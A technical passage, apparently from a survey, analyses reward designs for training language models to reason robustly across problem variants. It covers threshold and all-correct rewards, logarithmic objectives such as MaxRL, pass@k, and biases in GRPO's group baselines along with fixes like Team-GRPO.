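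GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the originals right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. That drop proves little by itself, since independent errors would give 0.733² ≈ 54%. But Zhou and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 was right on only the original in 16.5% of pairs and that its verdicts differed in 26.8%, so it was right on only the rewritten version in at most 10.3%. If the errors were unrelated to the rewriting, these two shares would be about equal, so the rewriting must have lowered accuracy by at least 6.2 points. The same calculation gives at least 4.3 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and for o4-mini, but only 0.6 for Llama 3.3, which is within the margin of error of about two points.

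Changing the conclusion and renaming symbols caused the most disagreement (about a third of pairs each), and changing the premises caused the least (16%). Faulty translations probably explain few of these cases. Zhou and colleagues audited 360 disagreements and found five false alarms, though people checked only the 54 cases that a language model had flagged. Comparing the two verdicts also misses the 14 to 22% of pairs in which the models gave the same wrong verdict on both versions.

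De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions each, including an unchanged one as a control for sampling noise. They conclude that larger models are less robust, because Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of cases and the larger Qwen3-235B in 69.7%. But their table shows that the larger model was more stable in the other two families they tested at two sizes (67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes, and 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss).

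A more basic problem is that the study measures how similar a model's text is to a reference solution, not whether the answer is right. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can be very similar as text. The study also ran each version only once, at temperature 0.7, and did not subtract the noise that the control could reveal, so the results provide little evidence about brittle reasoning in the sense used here.

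### Models trained with per-sample rewards

Yao and colleagues tested a base model alongside two models that other groups had produced from it by reinforcement learning. One of these, DAPO-Qwen-32B, comes from a variant of GRPO that scores each answer separately. These are the scores on AMC23:

| Model | Original problems | Average over variants | All variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
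| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 73.9% | 51.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the all-correct score from 3% to 70% in one case and to 52% in the other, without any reward for solving variants together. The relative drop from original problems to variants also shrank, from 18% to 7% and 15% respectively. These results make it hard to argue that per-sample rewards make reasoning more brittle than it was before training.

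They don't remove the weakness either, since SRPO-Qwen-32B loses 13 points on the variants. But it isn't clear that the form of the reward is the cause, because none of these benchmarks compares models that differ only in whether the reward depended on several variants. The models may also have memorised contest answers. Oat-Zero-7B, one of the smaller models, fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on the variants of AIME24, but only from 9.2% to 8.4% on those of AIME25, whose problems appeared a year later and were less likely to be in its training data. However, its AIME25 score started so low that it couldn't have fallen by as many points as its AIME24 score did.

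## Rewards that require a number of related prompts to be solved

The strict score of Yao and colleagues, which credits a problem only when the model solves every variant, can also serve as a training reward. Its usefulness depends on how many correct answers the designer requires. A model rarely earns the reward when the requirement is strict, but a lenient requirement can give a brittle policy a higher score than one that performs evenly across variants.

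### Mean, threshold and all-correct rewards

Suppose a variant group has n prompts and the model answers each once, in separate runs. Let r_i be 1 if the answer to variant i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S be the number of right answers.

- The mean reward is S/n.
- The threshold reward is 1 if S is at least m, and 0 otherwise.
- The all-correct reward is the threshold reward with m = n. It equals the product r_1 · r_2 · … · r_n.

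The expected mean reward is the average of the success probabilities p_i, so it is the same objective as scoring every answer separately. The expected all-correct reward is a product. Once the parameters are fixed, separate runs share no randomness, so the probability that all n answers are right is

J_all = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n.

The table shows these rewards for two policies. Policy A always solves three of the four pencil variants and never solves the fourth. Policy B solves each variant 75% of the time.

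| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At least 1 of 4 right | 1 | 0.996 |
| At least 2 of 4 right | 1 | 0.949 |
| At least 3 of 4 right | 1 | 0.738 |
| All 4 right | 0 | 0.316 |

Only the strictest threshold, which requires all four answers to be correct, ranks B above A. A designer might require only three, for instance to allow for a checker that sometimes rejects right answers, but this would give a perfect score to A, which fails whenever an irrelevant sentence appears.

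The four threshold scores in each column add up to 3, which is four times the mean reward, because a group with S right answers meets exactly S of the four thresholds. The mean reward is therefore the average of the four threshold rewards, and choosing one threshold uses only one of those four.

The product formula holds only because the model answers each variant in a separate run. *AR²* (2025) describes a similar reward for programs, which gives 3 points if a program passes every test case and −3 if it compiles but fails any. This reward is per-sample, because all the tests check the same program. If half of the model's programs pass all ten tests and the other half fail all ten, the chance of passing every test is 0.5, but multiplying the ten pass rates would give about 0.001.

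When a model answers each variant in a separate run, the all-correct reward can't detect this kind of dependence. A model that chooses a method at random in each run, a sound one 75% of the time and a useless one otherwise, has an expected all-correct reward of 0.316 over four variants. A model that always uses the sound method but makes a random slip 25% of the time has the same expected reward. If the first model answered all four variants in a single run with a single method, its expected reward would be 0.75.

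### A threshold reweights the gradients

To find the gradient of a threshold reward, pick one variant i and let S₋ᵢ be the number of right answers among the others. The group meets the threshold if at least m of the others are right, or if exactly m − 1 of them are right and the answer to variant i is right too:

P(S ≥ m) = P(S₋ᵢ ≥ m) + p_i · P(S₋ᵢ = m − 1).

Neither of the probabilities on the right that involve S₋ᵢ depends on p_i, so the derivative with respect to p_i is simply P(S₋ᵢ = m − 1). Doing this for every variant gives

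∇P(S ≥ m) = Σ P(S₋ᵢ = m − 1) · ∇p_i.

The weight on a variant is the probability that its answer decides the outcome. Under the all-correct reward, an answer decides the outcome only when all the others are right, so the weight is the product of the other variants' success probabilities.

Take a model that solves three variants 90% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time.

| Right answers required | Expected reward | Weight on the weak variant | Weight on each strong variant |
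|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.980 | 0.027 | 0.129 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.802 | 0.243 | 0.621 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.219 | 0.729 | 0.243 |

Under the all-correct reward, the weak variant has weight 0.9³ = 0.729 and each strong one has 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.243. This 3-to-1 ratio is the inverse of the ratio of their success rates. Requiring only three of the four to be correct shifts the emphasis to the strong variants. The weak variant affects the reward only when exactly two of the strong ones succeed, which happens 24.3% of the time. Most of the time, the three strong variants meet the threshold by themselves.

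Each of the last two columns adds up to 1, and every variant has a weight of 1 when the model earns one point for each right answer. The all-correct reward therefore weakens the signal from the weak variant, whose weight falls to 0.729, but it weakens the signals from the strong variants more. A higher learning rate can restore the overall size of the update for one group, but the right correction differs from group to group.

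Each variant's update depends on ∇p_i as well as its weight, and ∇p_i itself depends on the success rate. If each variant had its own single parameter, as in the toy model of the pencil problem, the slope p(1 − p) would be 0.21 for the weak variant and 0.09 for each strong one. Even the mean reward would then push the weak variant's parameter more than twice as hard as each strong variant's. The all-correct reward would push it seven times as hard, and the three-of-four reward slightly less hard. A lenient threshold therefore removes an advantage that the weak variant has in ordinary training.

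The same reasoning covers any reward R that depends only on which answers are right. Its expected value is a function of p_1, …, p_n and nothing else, so its gradient is always a weighted sum of the per-prompt gradients:

∇E[R] = Σ w_i · ∇p_i, where w_i = E[R | r_i = 1] − E[R | r_i = 0].

Under a per-sample reward, the weight on a prompt depends only on the model's success rate on that prompt. A correctness-based group reward changes the expected update only by allowing this weight to depend also on how well the model does on the other variants in the group.

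A designer could therefore get the same expected direction without a group-level reward. In the example, the designer could score each answer separately and give the weak variant three times the weight, adjusting that factor as the success rates change. The formula also implies that two right answers to the same variant receive the same expected credit, even if one comes from sound reasoning and the other from a shortcut. If a threshold reward makes reasoning less brittle, it must do so by shifting weight between prompts that share parameters.

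### Strict rewards are rare

The all-correct reward becomes very sparse on hard problems. If the model has an independent 20% chance of solving each of four variants, it solves all four with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or once in 625 attempts. Each attempt takes four answers, so the model has to write 2,500 answers on average to earn one reward. If each answer were scored separately, one in five would earn a reward.

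GRPO gets no signal when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this happens 17% of the time when one such variant is rewarded on its own and 98.7% of the time with the all-correct reward. Estimators that recombine answers from different attempts can find successes more often without changing the objective.

The true gradient is also tiny, so drawing more samples doesn't solve the underlying problem. When all n variants have the same success rate p, each has weight p^(n−1). For groups of four, that is 0.729 at p = 0.9 and 0.008 at p = 0.2, so a variant in the easy group has 91 times the weight of one in the hard group. With eight variants per group, the factor is about 37,000. Although the all-correct reward gives the most weight to the weakest variant within each group, across the training set it favours groups that the model has nearly mastered.

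One impossible variant can also prevent the model from learning from any prompt in the group. If the stored reference answer for the fourth pencil variant is wrong and the model never produces it, the other three variants have weight zero. If the variants were scored separately, only the faulty prompt would provide no training signal.

Many training problems are hard enough for this to matter. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in a widely used mathematics dataset. The researchers therefore show the model the opening of a human-written solution, using the shortest opening that leads to at least one success, and let it continue from there. They train on an equal mixture of the problems with and without this help. When tested without help on the hard training set, the model solved 10% more problems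 than under standard training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. The method does not use variant groups, but it addresses the same obstacle, prompts on which the model never succeeds.

### Partial credit and rising thresholds

A designer can make rewards less sparse by giving partial credit. The mean reward does this, but it treats A and B alike. A reward gives more weight to weak variants when each additional right answer adds more to it than the one before.

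To see this, let f(s) be the reward for s right answers, and compare two variants i and j. Let T be the number of right answers among the remaining variants. Then the difference between their weights is

w_i − w_j = (p_j − p_i) · E[(f(T + 2) − f(T + 1)) − (f(T + 1) − f(T))].

If the steps of f grow with each right answer, the expectation is positive, and the weaker of the two variants has the larger weight. If all steps are equal, as with the mean reward, the weights are equal. The three-of-four threshold has its only step at the third right answer, so either variant can have the larger weight. In the example with three strong variants, the two variants outside the pair usually succeed. The relevant steps are then the third and fourth, which fall from 1 to 0, so the weaker variant has the smaller weight.

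The squared mean, (S/4)², is a simple reward in which each additional right answer adds more than the last. It pays 1/16 for one right answer, 4/16 for two, 9/16 for three and 1 for four. B scores 0.609 and A 0.5625, so B ranks above A, as it does under the all-correct reward, though by a small margin. With success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the weak variant has weight 0.4 and each strong one 0.325. When all four rates are 0.2, every variant has weight 0.1375, about 17 times its weight under the all-correct reward. The squared mean therefore gives a denser signal, but it emphasizes the weak variant much less. In the first case, the ratio of weak to strong weights is 1.2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

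Another option is to reward each right answer and add a bonus for joint success. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar reward for pairs consisting of a video and an altered copy. A right answer about the original earns a reward, and it earns more if the model also responds consistently to the alteration. The same applies in the other direction. A simplified objective of this form is p_1 + p_2 + λ · p_1 · p_2, where λ sets the size of the bonus. The weights are 1 + λp_2 on the first prompt and 1 + λp_1 on the second. The weaker prompt again has more weight, and because neither weight falls below 1, the model can still learn from one prompt when the other is impossible.

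Alternatively, the designer can start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves. When all variants are about equally hard, a natural schedule is to use the threshold with the largest gradient weight, which is 1 of 4 while the success rate p is below 25%, 2 of 4 up to 50%, 3 of 4 up to 75%, and 4 of 4 after that. In general, with n variants, the best time to raise the threshold from m to m + 1 is when p passes m/n. At p = 0.2, starting with 1 of 4 instead of 4 of 4 raises the weight from 0.008 to 0.512.

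The schedule is risky when the variants differ in difficulty, because each threshold below 4 of 4 then puts more weight on the stronger variants, as the table of weights shows. By the time the average success rate reaches 75%, the model may have become policy A, which already earns the full reward for three of four. When the threshold then rises to four, the weight on the failing variant jumps to 1, but A never answers it correctly, so there are no correct answers to reinforce. Raising the threshold only once the weakest variant has improved would guard against this. So would a reward with growing steps, which never gives a stronger variant more weight than a weaker one.

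### Taking the logarithm

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of the all-correct objective splits into one term per prompt:

log J_all = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n.

If J is the expected all-correct reward for a group, the gradient of log J gives variant i weight 1/p_i, where p_i is its success rate. For a single group, this gradient has the same direction as the gradient of J, because ∇ log J = ∇J / J. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 1.11 and 3.33, the same 1 to 3 ratio as under the all-correct reward.

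Dividing by J changes the balance between groups. It multiplies the gradient of a group with four success rates of 0.2 by 625, and that of a group with four rates of 0.9 by only 1.5. Each variant then has weight 5 in the hard group and 1.11 in the easy group. The blocked group also receives a gradient again, since an impossible fourth variant has no effect on the weights of the other three.

One can't implement this by taking the logarithm of each reward, because log 0 is minus infinity. The training method has to estimate the gradient of the logarithm of a probability. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do so with a method they call MaxRL. They start from the series

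log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts at the prompt all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, whose gradient is ∇p. Each further term puts more emphasis on rare successes.

MaxRL samples N answers and averages the gradients of the log-probabilities of the right ones, dividing by the number of right answers instead of by N. The average gradient over right answers is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p whenever at least one exists, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update therefore has weight

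w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p,

which matches the first N terms of the series exactly. With 16 answers, the weight is 1.11 at p = 0.9, 3.32 at p = 0.3 and 14.9 at p = 0.01, where the full logarithm would give 100. The weight can't exceed N, so a nearly impossible prompt doesn't take over the update. In most methods more samples only reduce noise, but here they also change the objective. The version that Tajwar and colleagues recommend in practice subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by it, where GRPO would divide by the standard deviation. It matches one term fewer.

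With a logarithmic objective, it doesn't matter how the variants are grouped. The sum of log p over a whole training set is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers every prompt in the set correctly in one pass, so grouping the paraphrase of the pencil problem with the original or with a problem about train timetables gives the same total. Wanting every variant to be right supplies the justification for the logarithm that Davis and Recht found missing, at least if the designer accepts that the probability of joint success should enter through its logarithm. For those who find the weight 1/p too aggressive, *RL2ML* (2026) provides a family of objectives between the weights 1 and 1/p.

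These weights have helped in some experiments. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that a small network trained on mazes did better with MaxRL and four attempts per maze than with RLOO and 128. Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained with MaxRL on about 50,000 mathematics problems, matched or beat those trained with GRPO on four benchmarks. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a similar method that also uses the weight 1/p but still updates the model when every answer is wrong. On arithmetic puzzles that Qwen2.5-3B initially solved 2.5% of the time, this method raised accuracy to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO and RLOO. They found no notable difference for two models that had already gone through supervised training and started at 30 to 40%.

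That pattern makes sense, because 1/p varies most when many success rates are close to zero. These experiments all measured success on ordinary benchmarks, so they show that emphasising weak prompts can help training, but not whether it evens out performance across variants of one problem.

### Any of k answers, or all of k

Work on repeated attempts at a single prompt also uses thresholds. The best known is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. It suits tasks such as programming, where a user can test several answers and keep one that works. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "quite a lenient metric", but useful for difficult problems that allow several tries.

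The opposite requirement is that all k answers be right. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this as pass^k, since a company needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) proposes an intermediate measure that requires a chosen fraction of the k answers to be right.

For one prompt with success rate p, the two extremes and their gradients are

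pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, with gradient k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p,

pass^k = p^k, with gradient k · p^(k−1) · ∇p.

Pass@k and pass^k follow the threshold formulas, with k copies of one prompt in place of n variants. An answer decides pass@k only if the other k − 1 answers are all wrong, and it decides pass^k only if they are all right. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, in one pass@k method, a right answer has a positive advantage only if it is the only right answer among the k, and wrong answers have none. How the designer assigns credit matters, because Gao and colleagues point out that GRPO's advantages are all zero if every answer in a sample group receives the same pass@k reward.

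| Success rate | Weight under pass@4 | Weight under pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 2.92 |

Although pass^k is the strict measure, its effect on the balance between variants is the opposite of the all-correct reward's. Averaged over the four pencil variants, pass^4 is 0.75 for policy A and 0.316 for policy B. A scores 1 on three variants because it never fails them, however often it tries. The lenient measure, pass@4, ranks the even policy higher, with 0.75 for A and 0.996 for B. Repeating a prompt tests whether the model is reliable on that prompt, and A's results are perfectly consistent on every variant, including the one it always fails.

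*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends computing such measures for each task before averaging. Pooling A's results into a single success rate of 0.75 and then taking the fourth power would give 0.316, the same as for B. Picking a new wording at random for every attempt would also give 0.316 for both policies, since each attempt would succeed 75% of the time.

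Training on pass@k tests what reweighting does in practice. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Gemma2-9B for different values of k and tested it on MATH. Raising k from 1 to 8 increased the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first measure rose by 5.1 points and the second fell by 2.5. They also report that changing k during training can improve both measures.

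*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to conflicts between prompts. On each individual prompt, the gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as ∇p, but the prompts share parameters, so a step that helps one can hurt another. If the prompts with low success rates conflict with the rest, giving them more weight can make the update lower average accuracy.

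The same thing can happen with an all-correct reward. Suppose there are two variants and two parameters, with success rates 0.9 and 0.3 and gradients ∇p_1 = (1, 0) and ∇p_2 = (−0.6, 0.2). The all-correct update is 0.3 · ∇p_1 + 0.9 · ∇p_2 = (−0.24, 0.18). Per unit of learning rate, a small step in this direction lowers p_1 by 0.24 and raises p_2 by 0.18. This raises the probability of solving both variants but lowers the average success rate.

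Such conflicts are probably milder among variants of one problem than among unrelated prompts. In a small experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy problem together. An easy problem with similar text slightly sped up progress on the hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it a lot. When they tried pass@k training on problems the model almost never solved, larger values of k made the results worse.

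## Estimating the gradient when a reward depends on several answers

The weights on the variants describe the average update that a group-level reward should produce. Whether training produces that update depends on how the method computes advantages from a few sampled answers. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is harmless for per-sample rewards but can change the objective when the reward is group-level. In the simplest case, where all answers in the group share one reward, the subtraction makes every advantage zero.

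Suppose the model answers each of the four pencil variants once, and every answer gets a reward of 1 if all four are correct and 0 otherwise. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero whether or not all four answers are correct. With per-sample rewards this happens only in some groups, but with a shared reward it happens in every group, so more data won't help.

The failure is easier to miss when the shared reward is only a bonus. Suppose each answer earns 1 point for being right and another 0.5 if all four are right. Every answer gets the same bonus, so subtracting the mean reward removes it, and only the points for individual answers affect the updates. Accuracy might still rise during training, and the designer might wrongly credit the bonus.

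The shared reward can still give a correct but noisy estimate of the gradient if the baseline is a constant or the average reward of earlier groups. The group mean fails as a baseline because it depends on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

### How an answer affects the rewards of the others

Gao and colleagues work out what happens when the rewards in a sample group influence one another without being identical. In their setting, the model draws K independent answers to one prompt. Each answer's reward may depend on the other answers, but not on their order, and the objective J is the expected average reward of the group. They define two quantities for a possible answer y:

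- own(y) is the reward that an answer can expect for itself, given that it is y.
- ext(y) is the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect, given that one answer in the group is y.

Under a per-sample reward, ext(y) is the same for every y. For all rewards of this kind, the average update is a positive multiple of

E[ (own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ],

and the methods differ only in α. The true gradient of J has α = 1. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives α = 0. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has α = −1/(K − 1), and so does RLOO.

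The proof starts from the true gradient, which weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the group's total reward. Given that an answer is y, the expected total is own(y) + ext(y), so α is 1. RLOO replaces the total with the answer's reward minus the mean of the other K − 1 rewards. Given y, this difference has expected value own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1). GRPO's advantages are (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, so its average update points in the same direction.

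Because α is negative, GRPO makes an answer more likely if it lowers the rewards of the others in its group. Larger groups weaken this effect but don't correct it, since α approaches 0 and never 1. Gao and colleagues argue that a designer who doesn't want to credit answers for their effect on the others needs α = 0, so a negative α is wrong whether or not the designer wants to give that credit.

A diversity bonus shows how much this matters. Let each answer earn the share of the other answers that differ from it. An answer that differs from the rest then raises its own reward, and it raises the total of the others' rewards by the same amount. The true gradient therefore gives the bonus a weight of 1 + 1 = 2, while GRPO gives it 1 − 1/(K − 1). The fraction that survives is

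(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)),

which is 0 for K = 2, 1/3 for K = 4 and 3/7 for K = 8. It stays below one half however large the group is. With two answers the reason is plain: either they differ and both earn the bonus, or they match and neither does, so it always cancels.

Some rewards avoid this problem. If the designer splits one point among the right answers in a sample group, the group's total reward is 1 whenever at least one answer is right, which is pass@K. In exact calculations, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO reaches the optimum of this objective. Their calculations covered six kinds of reward and three group sizes, and GRPO did not do better than a baseline independent of the group in any of the 18 cases.

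### Crediting an answer with what it adds

Their remedy, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward with what the total would have been without the answer. If R(G) is the total reward of group G, the advantage of answer k is

A_k = R(G) − K/(K − 1) · R(G without answer k).

The second term recomputes the rewards as if the other K − 1 answers were the whole group. It doesn't depend on answer k, so it is a valid baseline, and the average update follows the true gradient. The advantage equals K times the change that answer k makes to the group's mean reward.

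Suppose the prompt asks for a random prime and the four answers are 23, 23, 23 and 29. Under the diversity bonus, each 23 gets 1/3 and the 29 gets 1, for a total of 2. Without the 29, the total would be 0, so the 29 has an advantage of 2 − (4/3) · 0 = 2. Without one of the 23s, the remaining answers would get 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which also total 2, so each 23 has an advantage of 2 − (4/3) · 2 = −2/3. RLOO gives the 29 an advantage of 2/3 and each 23 an advantage of −2/9, a third as much. RLOO and this method agree on the part of a reward that depends on only one answer, so under RLOO and GRPO the bonus has a third of the weight it should have relative to quality.

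A designer who knows this can triple the bonus at K = 4 or multiply it by 7/3 at K = 8, but no multiplier works at K = 2. If a reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the other answers, no multiplier is exactly right at any group size. Still, in calculations by Gao and colleagues, the best multiplier recovered on average 89% of the optimum at K = 4 and 96% at K = 8, compared with 11% at K = 2. The theorem therefore matters most to people who train with very small groups.

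Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward comes from comparing pairs of answers, because the comparisons already exist. A reward from a judge that reads the whole group would need K more calls per group. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues estimate the missing term from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. For groups of at least four, they calculate a variance 1.1 to 2.1 times RLOO's. Using more prompts per step reduces that variance but not GRPO's bias.

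They checked the theory by training Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 points, plus a diversity bonus. With two answers per prompt, the model trained with GRPO ended up choosing the best option every time, even with a bonus of up to 5 points. With a bonus of up to 1 point, the model trained with Team-GRPO ended up choosing the four options with probabilities of 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, each within half a percentage point of the prediction.

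The tests on more realistic data use GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers should reproduce that country's distribution. An answer's reward is twice the share of respondents who gave it, minus the share of the other sampled answers that match it. The best policy under this reward copies the country's distribution. But when only two answers are sampled, both receive the same penalty for matching, so it cancels like the diversity bonus, and only the popularity of each answer affects the update. GRPO should then teach the model to always give the most popular answer, which Gao and colleagues predicted before they ran the experiment.

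The table gives the squared error between the model's distribution and the human distribution on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 0.13 | same average update | same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With K = 2, GRPO made the model much worse than it had been before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were identical. The gaps at K = 4 and K = 8 are less informative. According to the theory, tripling the matching penalty at K = 4 would have given GRPO the same average update as Team-GRPO, so these gaps show the effect of leaving the penalty untuned.

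NoveltyBench tests models on open-ended prompts, collecting ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues trained on a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by a factor that grows with its distance from the other answers, using two answers per prompt and three random seeds. The number of distinct answers among the ten fell from 4.33 to 2.65 under GRPO and rose to 4.56 under Team-GRPO. The benchmark's utility score, which counts the quality of new answers only, fell from 4.01 to 3.44 under GRPO and rose to 4.61 under Team-GRPO. GRPO's first answers were better (9.04 against 8.51), so someone who reads only one answer would prefer its model. When training used eight answers per prompt, the gap in utility narrowed, with GRPO scoring 4.12 and Team-GRPO 4.68.

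Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, found the same hidden dependence in training on pass@K. Suppose two of four answers are right and the objective is pass@2. A natural credit for a right answer is the chance that a partner chosen at random from the other three is wrong, which is 2/3. Wrong answers get no credit. The ordinary leave-one-out baseline for one right answer is the mean of the other three credits, (2/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/9. But the other right answer's credit is 2/3 only because the first is among its possible partners. Without the first, its credit would be 1 and the baseline would be 1/3. Takashiro and colleagues therefore leave the answer out both when computing the other answers' credits and when averaging them.

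On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gradient's variance was on average 77.4% lower than with the method of Walder and Karkhanis, which is also unbiased but subtracts no such baseline. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, improved by 2.4% for this model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Two estimators for variant groups

The tournament theorem covers answers to a single prompt, and its proof relies on the model drawing all K answers from the same distribution. Answers to the four pencil variants come from four distributions with different success rates. The derivation below uses the same reasoning for the all-correct reward, but Gao and colleagues do not prove this result.

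Let the model write K answers to each of n variants. One option is to compare whole sets. The first answer to every variant goes into set 1, the second into set 2, and so on. Set k has reward R_k = 1 if all its answers are right and 0 otherwise, and every answer in it has the advantage

R_k − (mean reward of the other K − 1 sets).

This is RLOO applied to sets of answers instead of single answers. The baseline for set k is computed from the other sets, which contain none of its answers, so the average update is the true gradient of J_all = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n.

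The alternative is to compute each variant's ordinary RLOO advantage and multiply it by a weight taken from the other variants:

A_ik = w_i · (r_ik − mean reward of the other answers to variant i),

where r_ik is the reward of answer k to variant i, and w_i is the product of the observed success rates on the other variants. The second factor yields ∇p_i on average. The weight depends only on answers to other prompts, so it is independent of that factor, and its average is the product of the other variants' true success rates. The average update is therefore also the true gradient. A threshold reward works the same way if w_i estimates the probability that the answer to variant i decides the outcome.

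Lin and colleagues use this estimator in their CrossRPO method and prove that it is unbiased. They multiply each answer's reward by 1 + λ · w_i instead of w_i, which adds the ordinary reward for each right answer, and set λ to 0.5. For sets of more than three versions, they replace the full product with the average product over pairs of other versions. With eight versions and a success rate of 20% on each, this gives a typical weight of 0.2² = 0.04, compared with about 0.00001 for the full product.

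The weight and the advantage conveniently come from different prompts. The gradient of pass@K is also a weight times the ordinary gradient, but both factors concern the same prompt. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes a simple recipe that estimates both factors from the same sampled answers, so the estimates are correlated and their product is biased. In the one-parameter pencil model with p = 0.25, two answers and K = 2, the average step would be 0.19 instead of 0.28. The paper also gives an unbiased version, which estimates the weight for each answer from the remaining ones.

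### Comparing the two on an example

Suppose two variants of the pencil problem get four answers each. The answers to the original are right, right, right and wrong, and the answers to the variant with the irrelevant sentence are wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Pairing the answers in order gives four sets. Only the second set is solved, so its advantage is 1 and each other set's advantage is −1/3. In the weighted version, the observed success rates are 3/4 for the original and 1/4 for the other variant, so the original has weight 1/4 and the other variant has weight 3/4.

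| Answer | Comparing whole sets | Weighting by the other variant |
|---|---|---|
| Original, right, in the solved set | 1 | 0.08 |
| Original, right, in a failed set (two answers) | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Original, wrong | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant sentence, right | 1 | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant sentence, wrong (three answers) | −0.33 | −0.25 |

When the method compares whole sets, two right answers to the original receive the same penalty as the wrong one because each is in a set with a wrong answer to the other variant. This adds noise but doesn't bias the update, since right answers land in solved sets often enough in other batches to make up for it. The order of the answers is also arbitrary. If the one right answer to the second variant had come last, no set would have been solved and every advantage would have been zero.

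Averaging the first column over all 24 ways of pairing the answers gives exactly the second column. This holds for any number of variants, because a random partner is right with a probability equal to the observed success rate. The average over pairings can't be noisier than the estimate from a single pairing, and Lin and colleagues prove this for every fixed way of forming the sets.

The weighting reduces noise by an amount that depends on the success rates. The next table is for four equally hard variants, with eight answers to each and a separate parameter for each variant, as in the one-parameter model.

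| Success rate on each variant | Batches with a signal, whole sets | Batches with a signal, weighted | Variance of whole sets relative to weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 48% | 23 |
| 50% | 40% | 98% | 4.3 |
| 75% | 95% | nearly 100% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 1.0 |

The choice between comparing whole sets and using the weighted version hardly matters on variants that the model has nearly mastered. At a success rate of 20%, comparing whole sets would take about 23 times as many batches to reach the same precision. It needs four right answers in the same set, whereas the weighted version needs only one right answer to each variant somewhere in the batch. The weighted estimate is still noisy, with a standard deviation almost twice the true slope, compared with nine times the true slope for whole sets.

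For rewards based on correctness, the weighting adds only a few multiplications, since both methods use the same 32 answers and 32 checks. It requires much more work when a judge has to read all four answers together, because the reward doesn't split into a product of separate scores. Comparing eight whole sets takes eight judgements, but averaging over every possible combination would take 8⁴ = 4,096. A designer could instead judge a random selection of combinations, which would keep the estimate unbiased and reduce the noise further with each added judgement.

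Rewards for pairs of answers are an intermediate case. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) uses a checker that scores an answer to a prompt together with an answer to an altered copy of that prompt, and identifies converting these pair scores into rewards for single answers as the main difficulty. Eight answers to each version make 64 pairs, which is often few enough to score them all and average each answer's scores over its partners. The method described earlier that rewards similarity between answers to different paraphrases avoids the tournament effect, because its baseline comes from answers to the same paraphrase, and an answer does not affect the rewards of other answers to its own paraphrase.

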